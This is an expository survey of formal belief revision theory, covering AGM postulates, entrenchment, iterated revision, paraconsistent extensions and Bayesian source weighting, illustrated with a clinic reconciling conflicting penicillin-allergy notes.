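Only expansion has an explicit definition, and it doesn't help the clinic, because a belief set that contains both A and not-A entails every sentence. There are usually several ways to contract or revise a belief set, so AGM lists postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. The first six are basic and the last two are supplementary. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

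| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent believes nothing beyond what the old beliefs and p jointly imply. |
| Vacuity | If not-p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent just adds it. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only an impossible input produces a contradiction. |
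| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p and q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If not-q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p and q) | If q fits with the result of learning p, learning both together yields at least as much. |

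The supplementary postulates together require that if q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p, then learning "p and q" at once produces the same beliefs as learning p and then adding q.

Revision can be built from the other two operations by the *Levi identity*, named after Isaac Levi:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

The clinic first gives up not-A, which leaves it with no opinion about the allergy, and then adds A. The order matters because adding A first would make K inconsistent, and an inconsistent K implies every statement. A companion formula, the *Harper identity*, defines contraction in terms of revision: K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * not-p). To stop believing p, the agent works out what it would believe if it learned that p is false, and keeps only the old beliefs it would still hold.

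### How the blood group gets lost

Contracting a belief set takes more than deleting one sentence. Because K contains not-A, it also contains everything that not-A implies, including "not-A or not-B" (either the patient isn't allergic or the blood group isn't O), even though nobody at the clinic wrote that down. Together with B, this disjunction implies not-A, so the contraction has to remove either the disjunction or B.

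AGM's method is *partial meet contraction*. It starts from the *remainders*, the subsets of K that don't imply not-A but would if they included any other sentence from K. Remainders are closely related to the maximal consistent subsets used by Rescher and Manor. A *selection function* picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences found in every chosen remainder.

There are two extreme ways of choosing, and both go wrong. If the function always picks a single remainder, then, as Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, reports, revising by a sentence that contradicts the old beliefs leaves the agent with an opinion on everything. On learning of the allergy, the clinic would also form a view on whether the patient smokes. If the function picks every remainder, which is called *full meet* contraction, the agent ends up with only the new sentence and its consequences. In the clinic,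 B disappears like this:

1. K contains B and, because it contains not-A, also "not-A or not-B".
2. The sentence "not-A or not-B" doesn't imply not-A by itself, so at least one remainder contains it.
3. That remainder can't contain B, because the two sentences together imply not-A.
4. Full meet contraction keeps only what is in every remainder, so B goes.
5. Adding A doesn't bring B back, since an allergy implies nothing about blood groups.

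The prescription is lost in the same way. If the arrow means "not-A or", then not-A implies both "if A, give erythromycin" and "if A, don't give erythromycin", so K contains both. A belief set can't record that a doctor wrote the first and nobody wrote the second. K would be the same set if the doctor had never written the rule.

Full meet revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates, even though it discards every old belief that doesn't follow from the new information when the two conflict. Jin and Thielscher (2006) conclude in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that the postulates place no constraint on keeping old beliefs once new information contradicts them. They quote the philosopher Hans Rott, who called it "a pure myth" that AGM rests on a principle of minimal change.

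In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed the extra requirement that a revision leave unchanged any part of the belief set that shares no vocabulary with the new information. This would preserve the belief about the blood group, but it wouldn't yield E, because not-A is the only trace of the prescribing rule in the belief set.

### An ordering from outside

Gärdenfors holds that logic alone can't determine which beliefs to give up, so the agent needs further information about them. He proposed that the agent rank its beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment* and give up the least entrenched first. Entrenchment is different from credence, because the agent fully accepts every sentence in its belief set K. The ranking reflects how useful each belief is for inquiry and planning, so a law of nature would normally be more entrenched than a single observation.

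The entrenchment ordering must be transitive. If p implies q, then p can't be more entrenched than q, because giving up q would mean giving up p as well. "p and q" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts, since giving up the whole only requires giving up one of them. Sentences the agent doesn't believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top.

Suppose the clinic ranks not-A lowest in entrenchment, the prescribing rule A→E higher, and the blood group B highest. In Gärdenfors's definition, a belief q survives the removal of p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Rott showed that a simpler test, whether q itself is more entrenched than p, gives the same revisions. By this test, the clinic gives up not-A, keeps the rule and the blood group, adds A and derives E. It also gives up the unwanted rule "if A, don't give erythromycin", which had no support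 except not-A and so is no more entrenched than not-A.

Adam Grove gave an equivalent picture in 1988 using *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The worlds that fit the agent's current beliefs sit in the centre, and less plausible worlds lie in larger and larger spheres around them. To revise by A, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains any world where A is true, and believes whatever holds in all the A-worlds in that sphere. The clinic's three simple sentences allow eight worlds, which the ranking above arranges like this:

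| Distance from current beliefs | Allergic (A)? | Erythromycin (E)? | Blood group O (B)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes or no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes or no | yes or no | no |

The nearest world in which the patient is allergic (an A-world) is at distance 1, so the clinic comes to believe that the patient is allergic (A) and keeps its beliefs that the patient can take erythromycin (E) and has a particular blood group (B). If it had learned that the patient was allergic and also couldn't take erythromycin, it would have moved to a world at distance 2 and still kept its belief about the blood group. Full meet revision is the special case where all four A-worlds are equally far away.

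Several *representation theorems* connect these methods to postulates. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that the partial meet contractions are exactly the operations that satisfy six basic postulates for contraction. The operations that also satisfy two supplementary postulates are exactly those that can be defined by a selection function that always takes the best remainders according to a transitive ranking. Entrenchment and spheres define the same class of operations. Anyone who accepts all eight revision postulates must therefore revise as if they ranked the possible worlds by plausibility.

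But the theorems hold for every such ranking, including absurd ones. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) complain that the theory offers little guidance on how to get an ordering from users, data or experts. For a system that learns from conflicting sources, getting that ordering is most of the problem. The theory can turn a judgement that test results are better evidence than old notes into a consistent set of beliefs, but the judgement has to come from outside the theory.

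### Revising the notes themselves

The sentence that competed with B was a by-product of logical closure, so it never appears in a belief base. The clinic's base is {not-A, A→E, B}, and it has only one remainder when the clinic removes not-A:

{A→E, B}

There is only one remainder, so even full meet contraction gives a sensible result. Adding A produces {A, A→E, B}, which implies E. The clinic keeps the blood group and reaches the right prescription without ranking anything.

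The drawback is that the outcome depends on how people wrote the notes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers Smith's vote from the party's position and his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Each revision is reasonable given the person's grounds, which a belief set would not show. But if a nurse had entered "not allergic, blood group O" as a single note, the clinic would lose the blood group along with the mistaken allergy claim, and nobody's reasons would justify that.

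Belief bases also leave open which beliefs to give up. In an example from Gärdenfors, a database records that all European swans are white, that a trapped bird is a swan, that the bird comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Dropping any one of the four sentences would restore consistency, so there are four remainders. Full meet contraction would drop all four sentences. A person would doubt that all European swans are white and wouldn't consider giving up the belief that Sweden is in Europe, but that preference is again an ordering that doesn't follow from logic.

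*Kernel contraction* reaches the same choice from the other direction, by finding the smallest sets of notes that imply the unwanted sentence and removing at least one note from each. In the swan example there is one such set, containing all four notes. This suits a system that has to explain its decisions, because a person can see from the set which notes together imply the unwanted sentence.

### Learning several things in a row

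After the clinic has learned A, it has a new belief set but no new ordering, and without one it can't carry out the next revision. AGM leaves this open. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, showed that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and added four more. Their postulates apply to an agent's whole belief state, which includes the ordering as well as the belief set:

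- DP1: if q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. Learning something general first makes no difference if the agent then learns something more specific.
- DP2: if q implies not-p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. When a second report contradicts the first, the agent ends up where the second report alone would have led.
- DP3: if K * q contains p, so does (K * p) * q. If the agent would believe p after learning q, learning p beforehand doesn't change that.
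- DP4: if K * q doesn't contain not-p, neither does (K * p) * q. If learning q wouldn't make the agent reject p, it still won't after the agent has learned p.

Learning p must preserve the plausibility order among worlds where p is true, and the order among worlds where p is false. It also can't make a world where p is true less plausible relative to one where p is false.

DP2 rules out full meet revision. Suppose the clinic knows only B, then learns A, then learns not-A. Full meet revision keeps B when the clinic learns A, because nothing conflicts, but drops B when the clinic learns not-A. If the clinic had learned not-A straight away, nothing would have conflicted and it would have kept B. DP2 requires the two results to match. Jin and Thielscher proved that full meet revision satisfies the other three postulates, so DP2 is the only one of the four that directly protects old beliefs.

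That protection is limited, as an example from Darwiche and Pearl shows. A hiker sees a strange animal that looks like a bird and, as it comes closer, sees that it is red. An expert then examines the animal and says it isn't a bird. The hiker should still believe it is red, because the evidence about its colour was separate from the evidence about what kind of animal it is, and the expert corrected only the latter.

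Whether this happens depends on how the hiker reordered the possibilities after seeing the colour. Craig Boutilier's *natural revision* moves only the most plausible red worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the order alone. Abhaya Nayak's *lexicographic revision* moves every red world ahead of every world that isn't red.

| Plausibility | Before seeing the colour | After natural revision | After lexicographic revision |
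|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible | red bird, other bird | red bird | red bird |
| Second | red non-bird, other non-bird | other bird | red non-bird |
| Third | | red non-bird, other non-bird | other bird |
| Fourth | | | other non-bird |

When the expert rules out birds, natural revision makes red non-birds and other non-birds equally plausible, so the hiker no longer has an opinion about the colour. Lexicographic revision makes a red non-bird the most plausible animal. Both methods satisfy all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

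Jin and Thielscher add a postulate of independence that excludes natural revision. In effect, evidence for red must break ties in favour of red worlds, even among animals the hiker currently thinks unlikely. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, likewise narrow the Darwiche-Pearl methods to those in which the agent never completely ignores the second-to-last input. Lexicographic revision trusts a glimpse of red at dusk too much, because it then ranks every red world above every non-red one, however strong the earlier evidence against red was.

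DP2 can also discard good information. Suppose a witness says "it's a bird and it's red" in a single report, and the expert then denies that it's a bird. The denial contradicts the whole report, so DP2 requires the hiker to believe only what the expert's statement alone would have supported, and the hiker loses the information about colour. The hiker could have kept it if the witness had made two separate reports.

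According to its abstract, *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates are inconsistent, in a strong sense, with Parikh's requirement about unrelated beliefs. A learning system therefore can't adopt both in full, although each is a plausible attempt to stop agents from discarding too much.

### Was the record wrong, or did the patient change?

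Revision is meant for cases where new information corrects a mistake. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that a different operation, which they named *update*, is needed when the old belief was right but the world has since changed.

Suppose a robot's owner knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. In a case of revision, a visitor reports that the book is on the table, and the owner can conclude that the magazine isn't. In a case of update, the owner orders the robot to put the book on the table, and it does, so the magazine may or may not be there too. In both cases the new information is that the book is on the table, which is consistent with what the owner already believed. AGM's vacuity postulate therefore requires the owner to conclude that the magazine isn't there, which is wrong in the second case.

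Revision treats all the worlds the agent considers possible as one group and, among the worlds where the new sentence is true, finds those nearest to the group. Update instead finds the nearest such worlds to each possible world separately, then combines the results. If only the book was on the table, nothing changes, but if only the magazine was there, the robot's action leaves both on it, so the owner has to allow for both outcomes.

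The clinic faces the same question when a patient labelled allergic in childhood tests negative at forty. It can revise its beliefs, concluding that the childhood record was wrong, or update them, concluding that the record was correct at the time and the patient has since changed. The choice affects what else the clinic should doubt, because if the old diagnosis was wrong, other diagnoses by the same doctor may be wrong too.

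Adding dates to sentences removes much of the difference between revision and update. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that revision only needs sentences whose truth doesn't change, even if the world does. For example, "the patient was allergic in 1994" stays true even if the allergy later goes away. They show that once every sentence has a date, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update comes very close to satisfying the requirements for AGM revision. They also warn that update depends on strong assumptions, including a preference for explaining surprises by recent events. Under that preference, a negative test would suggest that the allergy had only just gone away, although it may have gone decades ago or never existed.

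### Does a belief come back with its companions?

The most disputed AGM postulate is *Recovery*, which requires that if an agent gives up p and then adds p again, all the original beliefs return: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. It is meant to prevent contraction from removing beliefs needlessly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend says the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source states that Cleopatra had a child. Under recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though the only source for this is a novel. This happens because the contraction keeps sentences such as "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which the original belief in a son implied. Once the reader learns that she had a child, it follows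 that she had a son.

*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends the recovery postulate. Its abstract disputes the counterexamples, though it accepts that some of the insight behind them is worth preserving. It also links recovery to the intuition behind DP2. Dropping recovery from belief sets has proved awkward. One well-studied replacement, *severe withdrawal*, uses Rott's simpler entrenchment test, but giving up one belief can then mean losing an unrelated one. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, giving up one of these beliefs would force her to give up the other, in at least one direction.

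Revision doesn't depend on whether contraction satisfies recovery. Gärdenfors shows that a contraction can violate recovery and still yield, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies all the revision postulates. After giving up not-A, the clinic might keep "if not-A, then B", but the next step adds A, which makes that conditional useless. A system that only corrects facts can therefore ignore the dispute over recovery. The dispute does matter for a system that sometimes withdraws a claim and later reinstates it. Such a system is better off with a belief base, where recovery doesn't hold in general. If the reader's base lists the son and the daughter as separate beliefs, the reader gives up both on learning that the book is a novel, and later reinstating "she had a child" restores neither.

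### Can a real system do this?

AGM assumes that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no person or computer can do. The assumption is harmless as a standard for judging beliefs if, as Levi does, we read a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing. A doctor who accepts A and A→E is committed to E, so if she hasn't thought of E, she has overlooked a consequence of her beliefs.

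Belief bases are finite, so a computer can store them, but to revise one it still has to test whether sets of beliefs imply unwanted sentences. Gärdenfors reports an analysis by Bernhard Nebel, which found that revising even an empty set of beliefs is coNP-complete, because it includes the problem of deciding what follows from a sentence in ordinary logic. The base revision methods Nebel studied that satisfy all the AGM postulates are no harder than that. So revision adds little to the difficulty of logical reasoning, which is already too slow in the worst case for a large database. Practical systems therefore have to approximate, and Almeida and Casals note that approximation may compromise the guarantees that made the theory attractive.

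### Should new information always win?

The success postulate is the hardest to accept for anyone who gathers data from many sources. It requires the agent to treat incoming information as "completely trustworthy", as Baltag, Renne and Smets write in *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015). If one page asserts A and another denies it, the agent believes whichever it read last, so an attacker can plant a claim by making it the last one the agent reads. Almeida and Casals add that a new belief loses its special status as soon as the agent has accepted it.

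AGM has no rules for judging sources. Its defenders can fairly reply that this is a separate, earlier step, and that AGM describes what happens after the agent has decided to accept a sentence. At that earlier step, an agent might accept only "this page asserts A" rather than A itself, which is safe even if the page is wrong, but AGM does nothing to encourage this. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, observes that a belief set revised by a sentence contains the sentence but no statement that anyone reported it.

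*Credibility-limited revision* builds the earlier step into the operation. The agent has a set of credible sentences. It revises normally by those and ignores the rest. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a version with an intermediate level, where a claim is too weak to believe but strong enough to raise doubt. If the clinic believes not-A and hears A, the possible results are:

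| Credibility of A | New belief set | Belief about the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| high | K * A | allergic |
| low | (K * A) ∩ K | no opinion |
| none | K | not allergic |

By the Harper identity, the middle result is the same as contracting by not-A. This option is useful in a clinic, where a patient's vague memory of a childhood rash may not prove an allergy but is a good reason to order a test before prescribing penicillin.

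These definitions, though, assign credibility to sentences rather than to their sources, so the system treats a claim that the patient is allergic the same way whether it comes from a specialist or an anonymous web page. To treat the two differently, it would need a separate set of credible sentences for each source. *Selective revision* is more flexible in another way, since it lets the agent accept part of a message. If a patient claims to be allergic to every antibiotic, a clinic could accept only that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

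All these methods treat one side as existing beliefs and the other as new information. That distinction doesn't apply when two hospitals combine their records. *Belief merging*, developed by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez among others, treats the sources symmetrically, so the order in which they arrive has no effect.

One common method measures how far each possible world is from each source's report by counting the simple sentences on which they disagree. Suppose two hospitals report that a patient has blood group O and no allergy, and a third reports blood group O and the allergy. The world that matches the majority's report has distances of 0, 0 and 1, while the world that matches the third hospital's report has distances of 1, 1 and 0. If the method picks the world with the smallest total distance, the majority's report wins with a total of 1 against 2, and the merged record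 shows blood group O and no allergy. If it instead picks the world whose largest distance from any source is smallest, the two worlds tie at 1, so the merged record shows blood group O but leaves the allergy open.

The first method is better if the hospitals examined the patient independently and each is more often right than wrong. If the second hospital copied the first one's record, there are only two independent reports, and it is better to leave the question open. Merging formulas can't detect copying from the reports alone, so whoever chooses a formula needs a record of where each hospital got its claim.

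## How should beliefs be revised when they already contradict each other?

AGM is built for an agent whose beliefs are consistent until new information contradicts them. The clinic's four original notes (A, not-A, A→E and B) are inconsistent from the start. Suppose a specialist tests the patient and confirms the penicillin allergy. Most people would drop not-A, keep the prescribing rule and the blood group, and give erythromycin. Of these steps, AGM requires only dropping not-A.

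### What AGM requires of an inconsistent belief set

The belief set generated by the four notes contains every sentence in the language. When the clinic revises it by A, the basic postulates have almost no effect:

- Inclusion permits only what the old beliefs and A jointly imply. They imply everything, so it permits everything.
- Vacuity applies only if the old beliefs don't include the denial of the input. These beliefs include the denial of every input, so Vacuity never applies.
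- The other four postulates require a consistent belief set that contains A and doesn't depend on how someone words A.

The belief set generated by A and B meets these conditions, but so does the one generated by A and not-B. The clinic could therefore end up believing that the blood group isn't O, even though its only note of the blood group gives O. The supplementary postulates also require the results for different inputs to fit a single ranking of possible worlds. Any ranking will do, because no world fits the old beliefs, so they don't determine which worlds should rank highest.

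Contraction gives an even stranger result, because a clinic that gives up not-A in order to suspend judgement ends up believing that there is an allergy. The Recovery postulate requires all the clinic's original beliefs to return if it gives up not-A and then adds it back. The original beliefs included everything, so the beliefs left after the contraction must contradict not-A, which means they imply A. Giving up A would likewise leave the clinic believing that there is no allergy. De Souza and colleagues observe that nobody can locate the source of the conflict in an inconsistent classical theory, which makes contraction somewhat arbitrary.

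Friedman and Halpern object to the idea that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can become consistent again by revising them. In their model, an agent's beliefs depend on how plausible it finds each possible state of affairs, and its beliefs are inconsistent only if it finds every state completely implausible. To become consistent again, it would have to find some states more plausible than others. In their model, an inconsistent agent stays inconsistent whatever it learns, and they call it a defect in the AGM postulates that such an agent can recover. They grant that AGM works well for an agent that hears p, then not-p, then p again, but this agent doesn't need to recover from inconsistency, since each revision can start from consistent beliefs.

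The objection is convincing for an agent that has only its belief set, but a clinic also has its file, which still shows that only the allergy is in dispute.

### Repairing a belief base

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed much of the theory of belief bases, where two contradictory files can still differ. One of its operations is *consolidation*, which removes enough sentences to make a base consistent. *Kernel contraction* does this for the clinic in three steps:

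1. Find the minimal inconsistent subsets, which are inconsistent but become consistent if they lose any one sentence. The clinic's notes have only one, {A, not-A}.
2. Choose at least one sentence from each of these subsets. The rule for choosing is called an *incision function*.
3. Delete the chosen sentences.

| Deleted | Remaining base | Allergy | Does E follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not-A | A, A→E, B | allergic | yes |
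| A | not-A, A→E, B | not allergic | no |
| both | A→E, B | no opinion | no |

The blood group and the prescribing rule remain in every row because neither is part of a minimal conflict. The clinic needs outside judgement only to choose between A and not-A.

Minimal conflicts can overlap. Suppose the file also records that a skin test was negative (T) and that a negative test rules out the allergy (T→not-A). This creates a second minimal conflict, {A, T, T→not-A}. Deleting A resolves both conflicts, while keeping A means deleting at least two other notes. A policy of deleting as few notes as possible would therefore drop A. The policy counts notes without considering their reliability, so it would drop A even if no test had taken place and a clerk had entered T by mistake.

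A base can also take in new information in more than one order. Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024), in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, distinguish these procedures for a new sentence p:

| Procedure | Steps | Does p always survive? |
|---|---|---|
| internal revision | remove not-p, then add p | yes |
| external revision | add p, then remove not-p | yes |
| semi-revision | add p, then remove the contradictions | no |

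Internal revision is the Levi identity. Semi-revision drops AGM's assumption that new information is always accepted, so it suits a system that reads web pages of unknown quality. It doesn't determine which pages to trust, because the incision function, which selects the beliefs to discard, must be supplied separately.

More seriously, classical belief bases can't settle one contradiction at a time. To remove not-A, the clinic must make sure the remaining notes don't imply it, but any contradiction left in the base implies everything, including not-A. If the 72 patients with mismatched allergies in Brinkman and colleagues' study shared a single base, the hospital couldn't correct one patient's allergy without first settling the other 71.

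### Changing the logic as well

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction about one patient doesn't imply anything about another, so the other 71 can wait. Several logicians have rebuilt AGM on such logics. Greg Restall and John Slaney adapted it to a four-valued logic close to FDE, and according to Middelburg, this adaptation has only minor consequences.

FDE also solves the problem of the lost blood group. In classical logic, B was at risk because B and "not-A or not-B" together imply not-A. This inference, disjunctive syllogism, is invalid in FDE. Nothing else puts B at risk either. On the valuation where A is true and not false, and every other simple sentence is both true and false, every sentence that doesn't imply not-A is at least true, but not-A isn't. The clinic can therefore give up not-A and keep all those sentences, including B, without ranking anything. It can keep the prescribing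 rule too, but in FDE the rule and A still don't imply E.

A tolerant logic also weakens the motive for giving up not-A, since an agent can hold both A and not-A without believing everything. The agent needs some other reason to remove it. Edwin Mares proposed that an agent keep a set of sentences it rejects as well as a set it accepts, and that revision keep the two from overlapping. The clinic could then accept both A and not-A, but it couldn't both accept and reject A. Priest has an agent weigh consistency together with other virtues of a set of beliefs, such as simplicity. Middelburg notes that every AGM postulate fails in Priest's model. Koji Tanaka examined how AGM's own constructions behave under several paraconsistent logics.

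### Protecting a belief from removal

Rafael Testa, Marcelo Coniglio and Márcio Ribeiro built two systems on logics of formal inconsistency, which use the operator ∘ to mark sentences that behave classically. Their system AGMp keeps AGM's methods and changes only the background logic. AGM∘ also gives ∘ a role in belief change, so an agent can have more attitudes to a sentence than in AGM:

| In the belief set | Attitude to A |
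|---|---|
| A | accepted |
| not-A | rejected |
| A and not-A | overdetermined |
| ∘A | consistent, whether or not the agent has an opinion on A |
| A and ∘A | strongly accepted |
| not-A and ∘A | strongly rejected |

In AGM∘, ∘A protects A from removal, so contracting by A doesn't change the beliefs of an agent that holds ∘A. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) interprets the operator as an agent's unwillingness to change its opinion, even about a question it hasn't answered. Its example is a mathematical conjecture, which someone may be sure is either true or false, and never both, without knowing which.

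∘A protects not-A just as firmly. If a clinic marks a mistaken allergy note with ∘, and a test later shows that the patient isn't allergic, it has to correct the file in this order:

1. Remove ∘A.
2. Remove A.
3. Add not-A.

Adding not-A before removing the protection ∘A makes every sentence follow. Only some logics allow that protection to be removed. Coniglio and colleagues compare two logics, RCbr and RCie. In RCie, ∘∘A is a theorem, so the protection is itself protected and can never be removed. They base their system on RCbr, which allows its removal.

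RCbr also lets logically equivalent sentences replace each other, which most logics of formal inconsistency don't allow. This made it possible to define an epistemic entrenchment ranking for AGM∘, with protected sentences at the top alongside the logical truths. RCbr has a strong arrow, so E follows from A and A→E, but this also puts B at risk again. A belief set that contains not-A also contains "if B, then not-A", so a clinic that wants to give up not-A can't keep both that conditional and B. It needs the ranking to decide which to give up.

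AGM∘ cannot repair a belief set once every sentence follows from it. Such a set also contains ∘ applied to every sentence, which protects them all from removal, so every contraction fails. Friedman and Halpern thought this outcome was right, but in practice software would have to check new notes against the protected ones before adding them, or keep an earlier copy of the file.

### Accepting a contradiction for a while

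External revision and semi-revision both pass through a stage where beliefs may contradict each other. Coniglio and colleagues argue that this stage is useful, and give the example of an anti-doping agency. The agency believes that a test is reliable (R), that the result was positive (P), and that a positive result on a reliable test means a violation (V). It then learns that the athlete took a legal supplement that was later found to be contaminated and can trigger this test. So the test isn't reliable in this case, and the agency now believes both R and not-R.

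If the agency trusts the report about the supplement, it gives up R and loses its grounds for V. If it doubts the report, it can reject it and keep R. It can also protect its rule about violations with ∘, so that it must revise some other belief instead. Entrenchment makes each choice explicit, but the agency still has to supply the ranking.

In the example, R and P still imply V while the contradiction lasts, so the agency has to know not to act on V yet. The belief set also contains V as a separate sentence, so giving up R removes V only if the ranking requires it. A belief base that had never listed V separately would avoid this dependence on the ranking.

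*AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (Eliano, 2026) extends AGMp to abduction, which is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A hypothesis counts as an explanation if it implies the fact when combined with the agent's beliefs but not by itself, and doesn't make every sentence follow.

Suppose the clinic has noted that the patient isn't allergic to penicillin, and believes that an allergic patient would get a rash from it. The patient takes penicillin and gets a rash. In classical logic, the clinic can't add the allergy as an explanation, because it would contradict the note, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. The clinic would have to look for another cause, such as a virus, or revise its beliefs first. In Eliano's paraconsistent version, the clinic can add the allergy as a hypothesis and keep the note until a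 test shows which is right. If the clinic had marked the note with ∘, the system would rule out the hypothesis, as classical logic does.

This is a reasonable way to keep an inconvenient idea, but the system adds the hypothesis to the belief set without marking it as a guess. It also accepts some strange explanations. If an agent believes "p or q" and not-q, then ∘q counts as an explanation of p, because ∘q restores disjunctive syllogism for q. Eliano concedes that this is controversial, since ∘ should mark settled knowledge, not conjecture.

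### Remove the contradiction now, or keep it?

The best argument for removing contradictions promptly is that people act on files. Two doctors who each read a different allergy note could give the same patient different drugs. Delay also makes a conflict harder to settle, because the nurse who wrote a note may forget the patient or leave the hospital. And a system that tolerates contradictions gives staff less reason to look into them, so they can pile up.

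However, nobody can remove a contradiction before finding it, and the search can take a lot of computation. Suppose ten claims can't all be true together, and the file contains two differently worded notes for each. A minimal conflict then takes one note for each claim, so the twenty notes contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal conflicts. Practical systems can use what Almeida and Casals call anytime algorithms, which give a rough answer early and improve it if given more time. But a large file will probably still contain undiscovered contradictions, and its users need a safe way to reason in the meantime.

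Removing a contradiction too early can also destroy information. Suppose the clinic deletes A in January because not-A is the more recent note, then discovers in March that not-A belonged in another patient's file. Deleting not-A now leaves the clinic with no information about the allergy. If it had kept both notes, it would still have A and could prescribe erythromycin. Coniglio and colleagues call this loss "the cost of consistency". Deleting both notes in January would have been no safer, because a doctor who sees no mention of an allergy may well prescribe penicillin.

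Some conflicts don't come from a mistake. In another of their examples, a father rules that his children may watch television only if they eat dinner, and may eat dinner only if they do their homework. He then lets them watch television today without doing their homework. The exception should override the rules today but not tomorrow, so deleting either would be wrong. It can even be reasonable to hold beliefs that can't all be true, as when an author believes every sentence in her book but expects it to contain a mistake.

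There is a stronger case for keeping contradictions in stored data than in the beliefs used to make a decision. A system can therefore leave the original notes alone and consolidate a copy whenever someone needs a decision. It should use the same incision function each time, or it may treat the patient as allergic on Monday and not on Tuesday. This takes more computation than deleting a note once, but a wrong choice in a copy is easy to undo. The clinic can avoid penicillin tonight, order an allergy test for the morning, and leave both notes in the file until the result arrives.

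## Can probabilities represent conflicting evidence?

While the clinic waits for the allergy test, a doctor may want to know how strongly the two notes support each answer. Probability theory can supply a number, but only after we restate the evidence as facts about what each doctor wrote. "One doctor wrote A" and "another doctor wrote not-A" can both be true, even though A and not-A can't. A *Bayesian* reasoner, who adjusts credences by the laws of probability, treats each note as a report that may be mistaken. The data are then consistent, and the reasoner is only unsure which doctor was wrong.

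### Weighing two reports

Suppose the clinic starts with a credence of 0.5 in A, or odds of 1 to 1. It then applies Bayes's theorem by multiplying the odds by a *likelihood ratio* for each report, which is the probability of the report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false.

1. A source that is right 90% of the time reports A. The probability of this is 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if A is false, so the odds rise to 9.
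2. An independent source that is right 70% of the time reports not-A. The probability of this is 0.3 if A is true and 0.7 if A is false, so the clinic multiplies the odds by 3/7.
3. The odds are now 27/7, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.79.

The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, whereas an AGM agent would believe whichever came last. The initial credence does affect it. If that were 0.1, the same two reports would raise it to 0.3.

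If two other hospitals copy the second note and the clinic counts it three times, the clinic multiplies its odds by 3/7 three times instead of once, and its credence falls to about 0.41. It now thinks the allergy less likely than not, although it has learned nothing new about the patient. The error is in the likelihood ratios the clinic used for the copies, not in Bayes's theorem. A hospital that copies a note without checking it will repeat the note whether or not it is true, so each copy's likelihood ratio should be 1.

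Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when a question has more possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes are then less likely to match. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives a formula for questions with one true answer and *n* equally likely false ones. Each source with accuracy *a* multiplies the weight of its answer by *na*/(1 − *a*). Suppose two sources that are each 70% accurate agree, and a third that is 90% accurate disagrees. On a yes-or-no question, the pair's answer has a probability of 0.38. If the question is which of four blood groups a patient has, the probability rises to 0.63.

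### Learning whom to trust

The clinic also needs to know how accurate its sources are, and it can estimate this without knowing the right answers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) do this in *Fast and Three-rious* for groups of three sources whose errors are independent. Their method combines unreliable labels into training data for machine learning.

For a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the rate at which a source is right minus the rate at which it is wrong. For two independent sources, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their *a* values. Three sources form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for each source's *a*.

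Suppose the first two sources agree on 74% of patients, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first source, *a* is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8, so it is right 90% of the time. The second and third are right 80% and 70% of the time. Sources that were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree equally often, so the method must also assume that the sources are better than chance on average.

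The estimate is wrong when one source copies another. If the third source is a perfect copy of the second, which is 70% accurate, the two always agree. The same equations then give both an estimated accuracy of 100% and lower the first source's from 90% to 66%.

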